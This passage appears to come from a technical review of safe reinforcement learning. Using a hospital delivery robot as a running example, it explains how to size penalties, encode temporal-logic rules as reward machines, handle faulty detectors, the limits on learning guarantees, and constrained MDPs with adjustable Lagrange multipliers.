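Any larger penalty also works, and the resulting policy is the best of all the safe ones. The hospital robot's ceiling of 300 is consistent with this because that robot always ran some risk of incurring the penalty. A safe agent in a deterministic environment never incurs it, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

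One example from Massiani and colleagues is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and earns 1 per second while falling, so a badly designed reward encourages it to go over the edge. If the robot discounts rewards on a time scale of one second and needs five seconds to cross the shelf, the penalty must be about 4.4 for a one-second fall and about 295 for a five-second fall. They conclude that when one unsafe event leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. The penalty should therefore apply at the edge of the shelf rather than the floor, and in the hospital example at the ward door rather than the laboratory report.

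Making the agent more far-sighted also gives a delayed penalty more weight, so a smaller penalty is enough, but only up to a point. If the agent keeps losing reward by staying safe, as on the shelf, greater far-sightedness also makes it count more of those losses, and the required penalty eventually rises again.

The required penalty depends on the other rewards as much as on the timing. In a simplified model of a satellite, failure meant crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earned 1 at its target position and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because a satellite heading for failure at high speed could still collect rewards as it passed that height. When it instead lost reward for high speed and for using the thruster, the required penalty was 136, because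 some safe states had become unattractive. A designer who finds that only an enormous penalty works might therefore look first at the other rewards.

The guarantee covers only rules that the agent must never break. Massiani and colleagues show that it fails when some risk is acceptable. In their smallest example, only one penalty value makes the right policy optimal, and it makes every other policy optimal too. This is one reason to state limits on acceptable risk as constraints. They expect penalties to harm performance if chance leaves no state perfectly safe. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for neural networks, where changing the value of an unsafe state can also change the values of safe states.

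Engineers have nonetheless applied this reasoning to learned controllers. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes that once its driving agent begins a dangerous sequence, a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. It sets the penalty large enough that every such sequence scores below every safe one. Whether that holds on a real road depends on the assumed number of steps.

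### Finding the penalty in stages

A designer who does not know the quantities in such a formula can measure them by solving easier problems first. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, do this for tasks in which agents must reach a goal state within a time limit, avoid forbidden states and keep some cost low. Their reward has four weighted parts:

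R = α · (goal reached) + β · (guidance towards the goal) − λ · (violation) − m · (cost)

They proved that, without randomness or discounting, the best policy under this reward solves the original problem if three conditions hold. The penalty λ must exceed the goal reward α, so that an agent loses more by violating a rule than it gains by reaching the goal. The guidance weight β must be zero, since agents could otherwise pursue guidance for its own sake. The cost weight m must be below α/τ, where τ is the highest total cost a rule-abiding policy could incur on the way to the goal, so that the goal reward always exceeds the weighted cost of reaching it.

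To find τ, the designer first trains agents to reach the goal as fast as possible with no safety rule, then uses their best time to set the penalty for the next stage. In that stage, agents learn to be both fast and safe as the designer gradually tightens the rule. The designer then determines τ from these agents. Each stage starts from the policy learned in the previous stage, so by the last one the agents can reach the goal and no longer need guidance.

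In the experiments, three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without coming within 0.3 units of each other. The goal reward was 10 and the calculated penalty for the fast-and-safe stage was 12.5. The agents collided more when the penalty was 1.25, while a penalty of 125 made them keep the safety distance but take longer and more often fail to cover the landmarks. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern with penalties of 1.05, 10.5 and 105 when the aim was to move as little as possible.

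These results come from three training runs per setting in one small environment, and the theorems do not cover random disturbances. Still, the results show why a penalty just above the bound is sensible. According to the theorem, penalties of 12.5 and 125 give the same best policy, but the agents learned less successfully with 125.

### Why large penalties slow learning

An agent has to try actions before it knows which are dangerous, and a large penalty greatly reduces its reward when it tries a dangerous one. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) explain that when a robot must reach a target among obstacles, low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

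The reward in their maze task shows how this happens. The agent gets 10 for reaching the target and −10 for a collision, and either one ends the episode. Each step subtracts 0.01 plus 0.01 times the distance to the target, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that starts one unit from the target and never moves loses 2 in total. Ignoring the small step penalties along the way, moving is better than standing still only if the agent reaches the target more than 40% of the time. If the collision penalty were 100, it would have to succeed 89% of the time. An untrained agent succeeds far less often, so it may learn to stay put and never gain the skill that would make moving worthwhile.

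Very large penalties can also prevent training from converging. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) trained agents with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each violation, then tested them with a safety filter. The return was highest at 0.1, and training did not converge with penalties above 1. The useful range was narrow, though these specific values apply only to that task.

### Ending the episode instead

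A designer can also end the episode at a violation, so the agent loses any later reward. If contaminated entry ended the hospital robot's run without reward, its return would be −k, compared with 6 − k for delivering after washing, so the robot would wash without any explicit penalty. *MOPA*, a method for safe reinforcement learning, uses this idea to replace the constrained problem with a decision process that terminates early and has the same optimal value function.

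Ending the episode deters an agent only if it would get a higher return by continuing. Suppose the ward is 15 steps away, so that even a direct delivery returns −5, and the off-limits operating theatre is two steps away. If entering the theatre ends the episode, the robot gets a higher return by going there (−2) than by making the delivery.

A softer version of termination causes a less obvious problem. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues identified it while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm (*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, 2026). Their method turns each violation into a probability δ that the episode ends. For a minor violation, such as walking too fast, δ grows with the size of the violation up to 25%, while a serious one, such as a fall, sets it to 100%. The method then multiplies the current step's reward and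 all later rewards by 1 − δ.

That factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for its task in one step and a penalty of 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If it also breaks a speed limit and δ is 25%, the total becomes −1.5. With a serious violation, it becomes 0. Either violation therefore raises the robot's total, and violations and excessive power use tend to occur together because fast, forceful movements use a lot of power.

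Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by making every part of the reward zero or positive. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power use P, they add a reward of exp(−P/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as it uses more. Multiplying the total reward by 1 − δ can then only reduce it, so the robot never gains from a violation.

In simulated lunar gravity, the trained robot placed its gripper within 3.2 cm of the target on average. It spent as little as a tenth of the time breaking soft limits that a robot trained without constraints did, and it never broke a hard limit. The experiments tested the constraints but not the switch from penalties to positive rewards, so only the algebra supports the switch. The robot will still break a soft limit slightly if the gain is worth the small risk of termination.

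The remedy suits a robot that should reach a pose and hold it until time runs out. It would suit the hospital robot less well, because if each step before delivery earned a positive reward and delivery ended the run, the robot would have an incentive to delay.

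## How is a rule about sequences of states turned into a reward?

Penalising the hospital robot for contaminated entry works only if its state records whether it has washed since its last visit to isolation. The hygiene rule is short enough for a designer to work out by hand what to record. With a longer rule, it is easy to record too little for any reward to work, or so much that learning becomes slow. In a more systematic method, which researchers borrowed from software verification, the designer writes the rule in temporal logic and a program converts it into a small state machine. This machine stores the information needed to apply the rule and issues the rewards.

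### From a rule to a machine

The designer starts by naming the events the rule mentions. The hygiene rule has three: the robot enters the isolation room, it washes, and it enters the ward. The designer also supplies a labelling function, which lists the events that occur at each of the robot's steps. A floor plan is enough to detect entry into either room, but detecting washing may require a sensor at the basin.

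Next comes the rule itself, in linear temporal logic. This language adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain the main ones:

- **X a**: a is true at the next step.
- **G a**: a is always true.
- **F a**: a is eventually true.
- **a U b**: a stays true until b becomes true, and b must become true at some point.

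Operators can be nested. To balance a pole, the rule is G up. To swing a pendulum to the top and hold it there, it is F G up, or "eventually always up". The hygiene rule is:

G (isolation → ((¬ward U wash) ∨ G ¬ward))

In words, whenever the robot enters isolation, it must either stay out of the ward until it washes or stay out of the ward forever. The rule needs the second option because "until" requires the wash to happen. Without the second option, a robot that went from isolation to its charger and stayed there would break the rule, even though it had put nobody at risk.

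A program can now translate the formula into a machine. The program groups histories by what remains to be checked, which gives the machine three memory states. In the first, the robot is clean and no restriction applies. In the second, it is contaminated and must stay out of the ward until its next wash. In the third, it has already broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. The designer attaches a reward to each move between these states. The table uses the earlier rewards (−1 per step, 10 for a delivery, a penalty of 5 for contaminated entry) for a robot that always has a delivery on board when it enters the ward.

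| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Enters isolation | Contaminated | −1 |
| Clean | Enters the ward | Clean | 9 |
| Contaminated | Washes | Clean | −1 |
| Contaminated | Enters the ward | Violated | 4 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | −1 |

This is a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes in full. In the paper's general version, each memory state can supply a reward function instead of a single number.

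Pairing the three memory states with the 20 positions gives 60 combined states, some of which never occur because a robot in the isolation room is never clean. The next combined state depends only on the current one and the action, so the reward is memoryless again. Q-learning therefore still works, but its table of values also needs an index for the memory state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return in the combined process as under the original history-dependent reward, so the conversion doesn't change which policies are best. Without discounting, a contaminated robot at the ward door still earns more by washing first, with a total reward of 5 rather than 4.

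Reward machines can express sequences, loops, alternatives and tasks whose parts may come in any order. They can count up to a fixed number by giving each count its own memory state, but they cannot count without limit, so they cannot express a rule such as "use the lift exactly as often as the stairs". The more common problem is the number of states. Five separate rules with three memory states each can produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which turns the hospital's 20 positions into 4,860 combined states.

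### Replaying each step from every memory state

A larger table takes more experience to fill. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid much of the extra learning by letting the algorithm use the reward machine, which the designer has already written down.

Suppose a clean robot steps from the door into the ward and earns 9. The doorway works the same way for a contaminated robot, so the algorithm can look up what that robot would have earned (4) and what its next memory state would have been (violated). It can then update the values for all three memory states from one real step. This technique is called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). When the values are stored in a table, CRM converges to the best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

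CRM is useful for safety because a robot that has only ever entered the ward clean can learn the penalty for entering contaminated without doing so. The robot must still have gone through the door in some memory state, and the designer must specify the rule correctly in advance.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM in several simulated settings. In a small office grid, an agent had to fetch coffee or mail, or patrol four rooms, without breaking any decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned all four tasks optimally, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning on the combined states. The gap was wider in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer. In a third test, a running robot with six joints earned a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points. With CRM, it averaged nine laps by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM was still no better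 than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

CRM helps when an agent can complete one stage of a task by accident while attempting another. It was unreliable when the running robot had to pass a chain of checkpoints to reach a distant one. A hierarchical method did better there. It learns a separate skill for each move between memory states, so the robot gets some feedback at every checkpoint. But it learns each skill without accounting for later steps, so in the office it fetches coffee from the nearest machine even when another would make the whole trip shorter.

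CRM also takes more computation, because it makes one update per memory state at every step. The hospital robot needs three updates per step, and an agent with five rules needs up to 243, although parallel hardware can reduce the added time.

The experiments measured reward, not violations, and in the coffee task the reward doesn't distinguish breaking a decoration from failing to deliver coffee. Breaking a decoration ends the run with a reward of 0, which is also what the agent gets if it never delivers anything. The two outcomes can also be equal under the optional reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that breaks a decoration before fetching coffee gets 0.9, while one that wanders forever gets 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. A designer who thinks breakage is worse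 than a missed delivery has to put a negative reward on the transition where a decoration breaks.

### Separating "never" from "eventually"

Ending the run or subtracting a penalty makes the agent weigh safety against the task reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) separates the two. Its method, ACQL, relies on the known result that every temporal logic rule combines a safety part (what must never happen) with a liveness part (what must eventually happen).

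ACQL extracts both parts from the machine. It first finds the dead ends, meaning memory states from which the task can no longer succeed. Any event that leads from the current memory state into a dead end is forbidden for now. Among the remaining exits, the events that the designer has marked as possible goals become the agent's current subgoals. For the task "deliver to the ward and obey the hygiene rule", the result is:

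| Memory state | Must never happen | Must eventually happen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Enter the ward |
| Contaminated | Enter the ward | Wash |

The ward is a goal in one memory state and forbidden in the other, which a fixed list of unsafe places cannot represent.

The subgoals help because an agent rewarded only for finishing the whole task may never finish it by chance, and so never learn anything. ACQL includes the current subgoal in the agent's state, which allows a technique called hindsight experience replay. If the robot heads for the basin and ends up at the charger, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful trip to the charger, so the agent learns to find its way around even when it fails.

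For safety, ACQL learns a second set of values. Each step has a safety score, positive if the robot respects the current prohibition and negative if it does not. The agent estimates the lowest score it will receive from now on:

worst future value = min (score now, worst future value from the next state)

It then considers only actions whose worst future value is above zero, and among those picks the one with the highest expected reward.

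The usual alternative is to add up discounted costs and keep the total below a limit, but the right limit is hard to choose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 per violation, a violation 40 steps away contributes only about 0.015, so a limit of 0.02 permits it. A limit of 0.01 rules out that violation but permits one 50 steps away. A limit of zero would rule out both, but a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero. The worst future value avoids this problem because it is negative whether the violation is 4 steps away or 400. Manganaris and colleagues add that it is easier to learn, since the agent only has to predict whether a violation will happen, not how much cost will build up. In practice, they discount distant violations early in training and gradually remove the discount.

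The safety condition applies to an average, which weakens it when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a worst score of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, so the action passes despite a 10% chance of a violation.

The team compared ACQL with two other methods on simulated robots. CRM with reward shaping ended the run at a violation. The Logical Options Framework learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The table gives the percentage of test runs that satisfied the whole rule, first for a quadcopter and then for a four-legged "ant" robot. For the endless loop, a run counted as a success if it completed at least one lap safely.

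| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 92.5 / 98.8 | 92.5 / 76.2 | 0 / 2.5 |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 95 / 85 | 15 / 8.8 | 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Loop between two goals, avoiding a region | 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

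The fourth task is the closest to the hygiene rule, because reaching the first goal lifts the prohibition, just as washing does. CRM's scores are little help in judging its approach to safety, since it also failed the two tasks without a safety rule. The Logical Options Framework is a better comparison. It did well on tasks without a forbidden region but was unreliable on tasks with one, even with a penalty of 1,000 per step. ACQL still failed one run in eight on the fourth task with the ant, either by entering the forbidden region or by missing a goal.

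Both of ACQL's main ideas were necessary. Without hindsight replay, its average success rate across the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the worst future value with a sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with safety rules from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four limits on that sum.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. They then ran it successfully on a real arm, in a cabinet that matched the simulated one exactly, but they do not give a success rate for the real arm. The method also cannot handle some temporal logic rules, such as "eventually always up", which the type of machine it uses cannot represent.

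### Faulty detectors

A reward machine responds only to the events that the labelling function reports, so detector errors can make its record of past events wrong. Missing a wash does much less harm than missing a visit to isolation. If the basin sensor misses a wash, the machine still lists the robot as contaminated, and the robot wastes four steps washing again. If the system misses a visit to isolation, the machine lists a contaminated robot as clean, and the robot goes straight to the ward and earns the full reward of 9.

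Suppose the system misses one isolation visit in 20. A robot that follows the machine perfectly will then break the hygiene rule on 5% of its trips from isolation, but the training record will show no violations. To measure the true rate, a tester needs a separate way to observe the robot.

A systematic error is worse than a random one because the agent can learn to exploit it. If the basin sensor registers a wash whenever the robot rolls past, then rolling past without stopping earns more than washing, so the best policy under that reward never washes properly.

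One remedy is to store a probability of contamination in the memory instead of a yes or no. If the penalty is 100 for a contaminated entry and 1 for each of the four steps that washing takes, the robot should wash whenever the probability is above 4%. However, the state can then take many more values, and the designer must know how often each detector fails.

### Noisy rewards and unknown machines

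Noisy rewards cause less trouble, provided the designer knows the reward machine. Q-learning averages over many attempts, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that it still converges to the best policy when each transition gives a random reward.

Noisy rewards make it hard for an agent to learn the machine from its own experience. In one of that paper's examples, an agent collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events can earn 0.95 on one run and 1 on the next, so no ordinary reward machine fits both runs. Even when one does fit the data, it may have many extra memory states that only reproduce the noise.

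The paper's algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose expected rewards are within a known margin of the observed ones. A constraint solver tries machines with one memory state, then two, and so on. When a new run contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the reward values and rebuilds the structure only if that fails. In the limit, it finds a machine with the right expected rewards. The algorithm must be given a bound on the noise, and the noise must not hide the difference between two rewards. A reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1 would break this second condition, because the first range lies inside the second but has a different average.

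In the market task, the new algorithm found the best policy faster than a simpler one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An older algorithm that assumed noise-free rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. Without the noise, all three did equally well.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) learns a machine with L*, a classic algorithm that identifies an unknown machine from the outputs that follow particular sequences of inputs. An agent can only find these outputs by making each sequence happen and observing the reward. Because actions can have random results, the method calculates which actions are most likely to produce the sequence, or will produce it soonest on average. This calculation requires knowledge of how the environment behaves. The method also requires that the agent can be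 returned to the start at any time.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not even need a list of events. It searches recorded runs for conflicts, in which the same step earned different rewards. In the hospital's records, stepping from the door into the ward sometimes earns 9 and sometimes 4. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest set of memory states that explains all such conflicts, starting with two. With enough data, it could find that isolation and washing make the difference, even though neither was marked as relevant beforehand.

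These methods are a poor way to obtain a safety rule, and a hospital that already knows its rule can write it down instead. The methods recover a rule that the rewards already enforce, and only from data that include violations. If no robot in the records ever entered the ward while contaminated, there is no conflict to explain, and the smallest machine omits the hygiene rule.

### What training can guarantee

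The convergence proofs for CRM and ACQL assume unlimited training. They don't establish how well a robot will perform after a given number of training steps, which a hospital would want to know.

The standard form of such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one after a number of steps that depends only on ε, δ, the rule and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

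Yang and colleagues proved that a temporal logic rule has such an algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the rule. "Stay in the corridor for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "never enter q" does not, because a run can avoid q for a million steps and then enter it. "Eventually reach h" also fails, because a run that has not yet reached h may still reach it later. The hygiene rule fails too if the robot runs for ever.

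Two small environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first, action 1 moves it to h with probability p, and action 2 moves it to q with probability p. If the move doesn't happen, the agent stays in g. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Once the agent reaches h or q, it stays there, and the rule is "never reach q".

An agent that always takes the right action is certain to satisfy the rule, while one that always takes the wrong action is certain to break it eventually, however small p is. The two environments look identical until the agent has left g at least once, so without further information it can only guess which one it is in. Every policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that almost always succeeds in one almost always fails in the other.

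The chance that N steps reveal the difference is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.00001 and N = 10,000, this is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, a guess is right half the time at best, so no algorithm can guarantee more than about a 55% chance of a good policy in both environments. Raising that limit to 90% takes about 161,000 steps, or ten times as many if p is ten times smaller. Since p is unknown to the agent, no number of steps chosen in advance can guarantee a 90% chance.

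Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 in the main example. All of the algorithms needed more steps as p fell. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real environments are easier to learn in, but safety rules are meant to cover even dangers that appear once in 100,000 steps.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety rules in general. They attribute this to how sensitive a "never" rule is to small changes in probability. In one of their environments, a certain action keeps the agent safe for ever. If that action's success rate falls even slightly below 100%, repeating it for ever leads to certain failure, and the best choice becomes a different action that was certain to fail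 in the original environment. A learner that estimates probabilities from data will always be slightly off, and here a slight error can make it choose the wrong action.

### Ways round the limit

The most direct way around this problem is to give the rule a deadline. Suppose a shift lasts 1,000 steps and the rule is "do not reach q during this shift". In the two-environment example with p = 0.00001, the wrong action leads to q during the shift only about 1% of the time, so the agent's choice of action doesn't matter to a user who tolerates a 1% error. But the deadline removes any guarantee about later shifts, and the risk accumulates. At 1% per shift, the chance of at least one violation over 250 shifts is about 92%.

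Discounting acts as a soft deadline by making later rewards count for less. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved that a goal is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change a run's score by more than that tolerance. Reward machines with discounted rewards meet this condition. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after step 66 add less than 0.01 in total. The goal "never reach q" does not meet the condition, because a single late step can change the score from 1 to 0.

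The agent then learns a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward, which may be a bad policy for the rule. Suppose one route has a 10% chance of an immediate violation but is otherwise safe, while another always leads to a violation at step 50. The first route satisfies the rule 90% of the time and the second never does. With a penalty of p for a violation and a discount factor of 0.9, the first route loses 0.1p on average and the second only about 0.005p. The agent therefore takes the second route, and a larger penalty does not help because it increases both losses by the same factor.

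Alur and colleagues proved that for some layouts, whatever discounted reward machine the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. A discount factor close enough to 1 can solve this problem in any one environment, but how close depends on probabilities the designer does not know.

They also showed that averaging the reward over an endless run gives the right answer for "never" and "eventually" rules. If the agent earns 1 for every step before the first violation and 0 from then on, the long-run average equals the probability of never breaking the rule. The first route scores 0.9 and the second 0. The agent now chooses the right policy, but the PAC guarantee is lost again, because the long-run average is as fragile as the rule.

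Some algorithms give no guarantee in advance and instead report an error bound after training. This bound is valid but may be too loose to be useful. Yang and colleagues note that one such algorithm can return a bound of 1, which is uninformative because the error in an estimated probability can never exceed 1.

A designer who wants to keep the original rule can instead supply knowledge about the environment. If engineers can assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 1,600 steps are enough for 90% confidence in the two-environment example. Other algorithms use the time the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. The assumption may be reasonable for the hospital robot's movements, since a working robot that tries to turn left nearly always does. It is harder to defend for people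 stepping out of doorways or a fire door that jams once a year.

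## When should safety be a constraint rather than part of the reward?

Some safety requirements tolerate a little risk. The hospital in the earlier example wanted as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most 0.10 collisions a day. Skalse and Abate proved that no single memoryless reward ranks policies this way, but the designer can give the limit to the training algorithm as a constraint separate from the reward.

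A safety constraint helps most when the designer knows how much risk is acceptable but not how many deliveries would justify a collision. The designer can't set a constraint if nobody can specify a limit on risk. If the rule is absolute and the agent can always obey it, a large enough penalty, such as the Minmax penalty, leads to a safe policy without a constraint.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

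A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs to the usual reward. Each cost has a limit, and the agent's problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Learning agents usually tackle this with the Lagrangian method, which combines the return and the cost in one formula:

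L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, and the method then adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [J_C(π) − d])

The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it.

The hospital had three policies: cautious (10 deliveries and 0.05 collisions a day), brisk (12 and 0.10) and rushed (20 and 0.20). Suppose the robot finds the best of the three before each adjustment, and η is 100. The rushed policy is best while λ is below 66.7, and the cautious one is best above that. Starting from zero, seven rushed rounds raise λ to 70, and then a cycle begins:

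| λ | Best policy | Collisions above the limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Cautious | −0.05 | 65 |
| 65 | Rushed | +0.10 | 75 |
| 75 | Cautious | −0.05 | 70 |

The robot is cautious in two rounds out of three and rushed in the other, the same mixture that gave the best plan under the limit earlier. But each round produces only one of these behaviors, so if the hospital stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot will either be needlessly slow or collide twice as often as the limit allows.

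*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) proved that averaging over rounds works for a much wider class of goals. In a convex decision process, the agent minimises a convex function of how often it takes each action in each state. Examples include limiting average cost, imitating an expert's pattern of visits, and exploring all states as evenly as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, while the goal may require randomising.

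Zahavy and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player chooses policies and the other keeps changing the rewards. With suitable learning algorithms for both players, the error of the average of the first K policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore solve these problems, as long as the reward changes during training.

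### Why the correct weight is not enough

A designer might let λ settle and then train a new agent with that value as a fixed penalty. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a two-state example to show why this fails. The agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts.

| Step | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
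| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

The expected safety score must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left 75% of the time and, when it does, stays there with probability p. Then:

expected reward = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p) = 1 − 0.75p

expected safety score = 0.25 − 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.5

The limit requires p to be at least 2/3. Since the reward falls as p rises, the best permitted policy stays left with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. Of the two deterministic policies, always moving earns 1 but breaks the limit with a safety score of −0.5, while always staying is permitted but earns only 0.25.

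We can merge the two columns into one reward by adding λ times the safety score. Moving from the left then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At the correct weight, λ = 1, both actions earn 0 and every policy has the same total, 0.5. This reward doesn't favor moving with probability 2/3 over any other policy, so an agent trained on it may well learn to move every time.

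Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent adapts. The adjustable multiplier corresponds to the adapting opponent, and fixing it removes the pressure towards the right mixture.

Szepesvári also argues that the multiplier should adjust much faster than the policy. In a small simulation, the policy converged when the multiplier was faster and kept swinging between its extremes when the policy was faster. The hospital robot swings for the same reason, since it finds its best policy before each adjustment of the multiplier. He says almost all published methods that use two speeds have them the wrong way round, though he had not seen a complete proof that his version works.

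However, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a fixed modified reward is enough if the objective also includes a strictly convex regulariser, an extra term that can remove ties between policies. Many algorithms already include such a term as a small bonus for randomness. In the two-state example, a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the choice (a measure of how random it is) makes p = 2/3 the only best policy when the weight is about 1.07. The designer still has to find that weight, which depends on conditions such as how often the agent starts on the left. If that falls from 75% to 60%, the correct value of p drops to 1/3 and the weight to about 0.93.

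### Decisions made by chance

The best permitted policy in the two-state example chooses at random, and people may find this hard to accept. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Engineers can make the choice reproducible by controlling the random number generator, but the customer still gets no reason for it. If the hospital robot is rushed on one day in three and injures someone on a rushed day, the true explanation is that it was rushed that day by chance.

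The hospital could insist on a policy that never randomises, but in the two-state example this halves the reward. In general, deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, as is estimating the Minmax penalty accurately.

Szepesvári's proof, which draws on a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg, turns a famous puzzle into a constrained decision process. The puzzle gives a map of one-way streets and asks whether a round trip can visit every place exactly once. Let the agent earn 1 each time it leaves home, with a discount factor of 1/2. If it returns home every m steps, its return is:

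1 + (1/2)ᵐ + (1/2)²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − (1/2)ᵐ)

On a map with four places, a full tour has a return of about 1.067, a loop of three places about 1.143, and a route that never comes back to its start exactly 1. An upper and a lower limit on the return can together restrict it to the value for a full tour. A deterministic policy then meets both limits only if it makes a full tour, so a fast way to test whether such a policy exists would also be a fast way to test whether the map has a full tour.

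If the agent may randomise, finding a permitted policy becomes a linear program, which computers can usually solve efficiently. However, a randomised policy is harder to explain.

The conflict is milder than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the worst case and a policy usually needs little randomness. With n constraints, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most n states. A hospital robot with one limit on collisions could follow fixed rules everywhere except at a single junction, where it might take the short cut one time in three. Staff could easily learn that rule, but nobody could explain why the robot chose one route over the other on a particular trip.

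### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints for requirements that are not negotiable. One of their arguments is that a fixed penalty can fail more badly than in Szepesvári's example, where the right policy at least ties for best. Suppose the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos(x) is as small as possible while sin(x) is at most 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos(x) is about 0.87. A fixed penalty of c replaces this problem with:

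minimise cos(x) + c · sin(x)

If the penalty weight c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is far below the limit but cos(x) is 1, its worst value. At c = 1, both ends score 1 and the right answer scores 1.37, which is worse, so no value of c selects the right answer.

The simplest multiplier updates do not converge on this problem either. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried by damping the updates, so that the multiplier depends on the current violation as well as the sum of past ones.

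Another objection to penalties is that finding a good one can take many training runs. In one experiment, a neural network had to work with about half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. Two found penalties that left too few parameters (25%) and too many (85%), and five more closed in on 50%. A constrained method can reach the same target in one run.

In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the classifier trained with the penalty that came closest. The team acknowledges that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to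 the training time in this test and less than 2% in the other.

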